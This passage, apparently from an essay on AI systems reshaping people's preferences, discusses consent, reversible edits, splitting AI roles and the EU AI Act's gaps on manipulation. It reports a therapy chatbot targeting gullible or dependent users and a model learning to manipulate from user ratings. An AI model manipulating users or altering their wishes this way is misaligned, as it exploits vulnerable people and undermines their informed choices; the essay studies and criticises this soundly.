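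An edit can be reversed only if someone has the means to do it. For an emulation, that requires keeping a record of the old preferences and paying to store it. A full rollback would erase everything since the edit, so a record that lets someone restore only the edited wish is much more useful. Ruth should also be able to name a person, perhaps her sister, who can ask for a review on her behalf, because the edited Ruth may never ask for one. Her sister shouldn't be able to order the reversal alone, because the contented Ruth is a person too, and restoring the longing against her will would be another edit without consent.

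In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar suggested reducing the difference in power itself. Some of this could be done without making the system less able to help. One system could advise Ruth, a second could carry out the operation, and neither would manage her pension. The adviser could delete what it learns about when she is loneliest. She could also have an equally capable system of her own, whose developers gain nothing from the edit, to look for what the adviser left out. She would then depend on that system being honest, but she would be as badly off as with one system only if both deceived her in the same way.

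### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied since February 2025. It prohibits marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to. A separate prohibition covers systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

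The Act refers to effects as well as aims, so it could cover some manipulation that nobody intended. But it is arguable whether the word "purposefully" applies to a model that learned to manipulate users from their thumbs-up ratings. The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out users who were gullible or too dependent on it, and the Act's list of vulnerabilities includes neither trait. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 had listed known or predicted personality traits.

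In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the draft Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences, and the final text has the same focus. A system could change what someone wants now but affect what she does only years later, when it would be hard to connect the two. Franklin et al. proposed that the Act also prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

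Ruth's case shows the gap they have in mind. If a system quietly makes her content with her flat, she just stops looking at the photographs and makes no decision that a lawyer could point to. It would also be hard to prove significant harm to a woman who says she has never been happier. A lawyer could perhaps argue that she would otherwise have moved nearer to her old neighbours, but would have to show that she would have acted on a wish she no longer has.

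Adding preferences to the Act would close this gap, but it would also bring in advertising, teaching, and music recommendations, all of which try to change what people like. The Act's scope would then depend on the meaning of "distort". Franklin, Tomei and Gorman offer some help. They consider a decision informed if the person understands it, has accurate information, isn't being manipulated, and knows how the AI is influencing her. Daniel could meet that standard, but Elsa couldn't. To tell the two cases apart, a court would need evidence of how each change came about, including what the system's developers had rewarded, whether the person could leave, and what the person had said beforehand about being changed. Asking Daniel and Elsa whether they were glad to have changed would tell the court little, because both would say yes.
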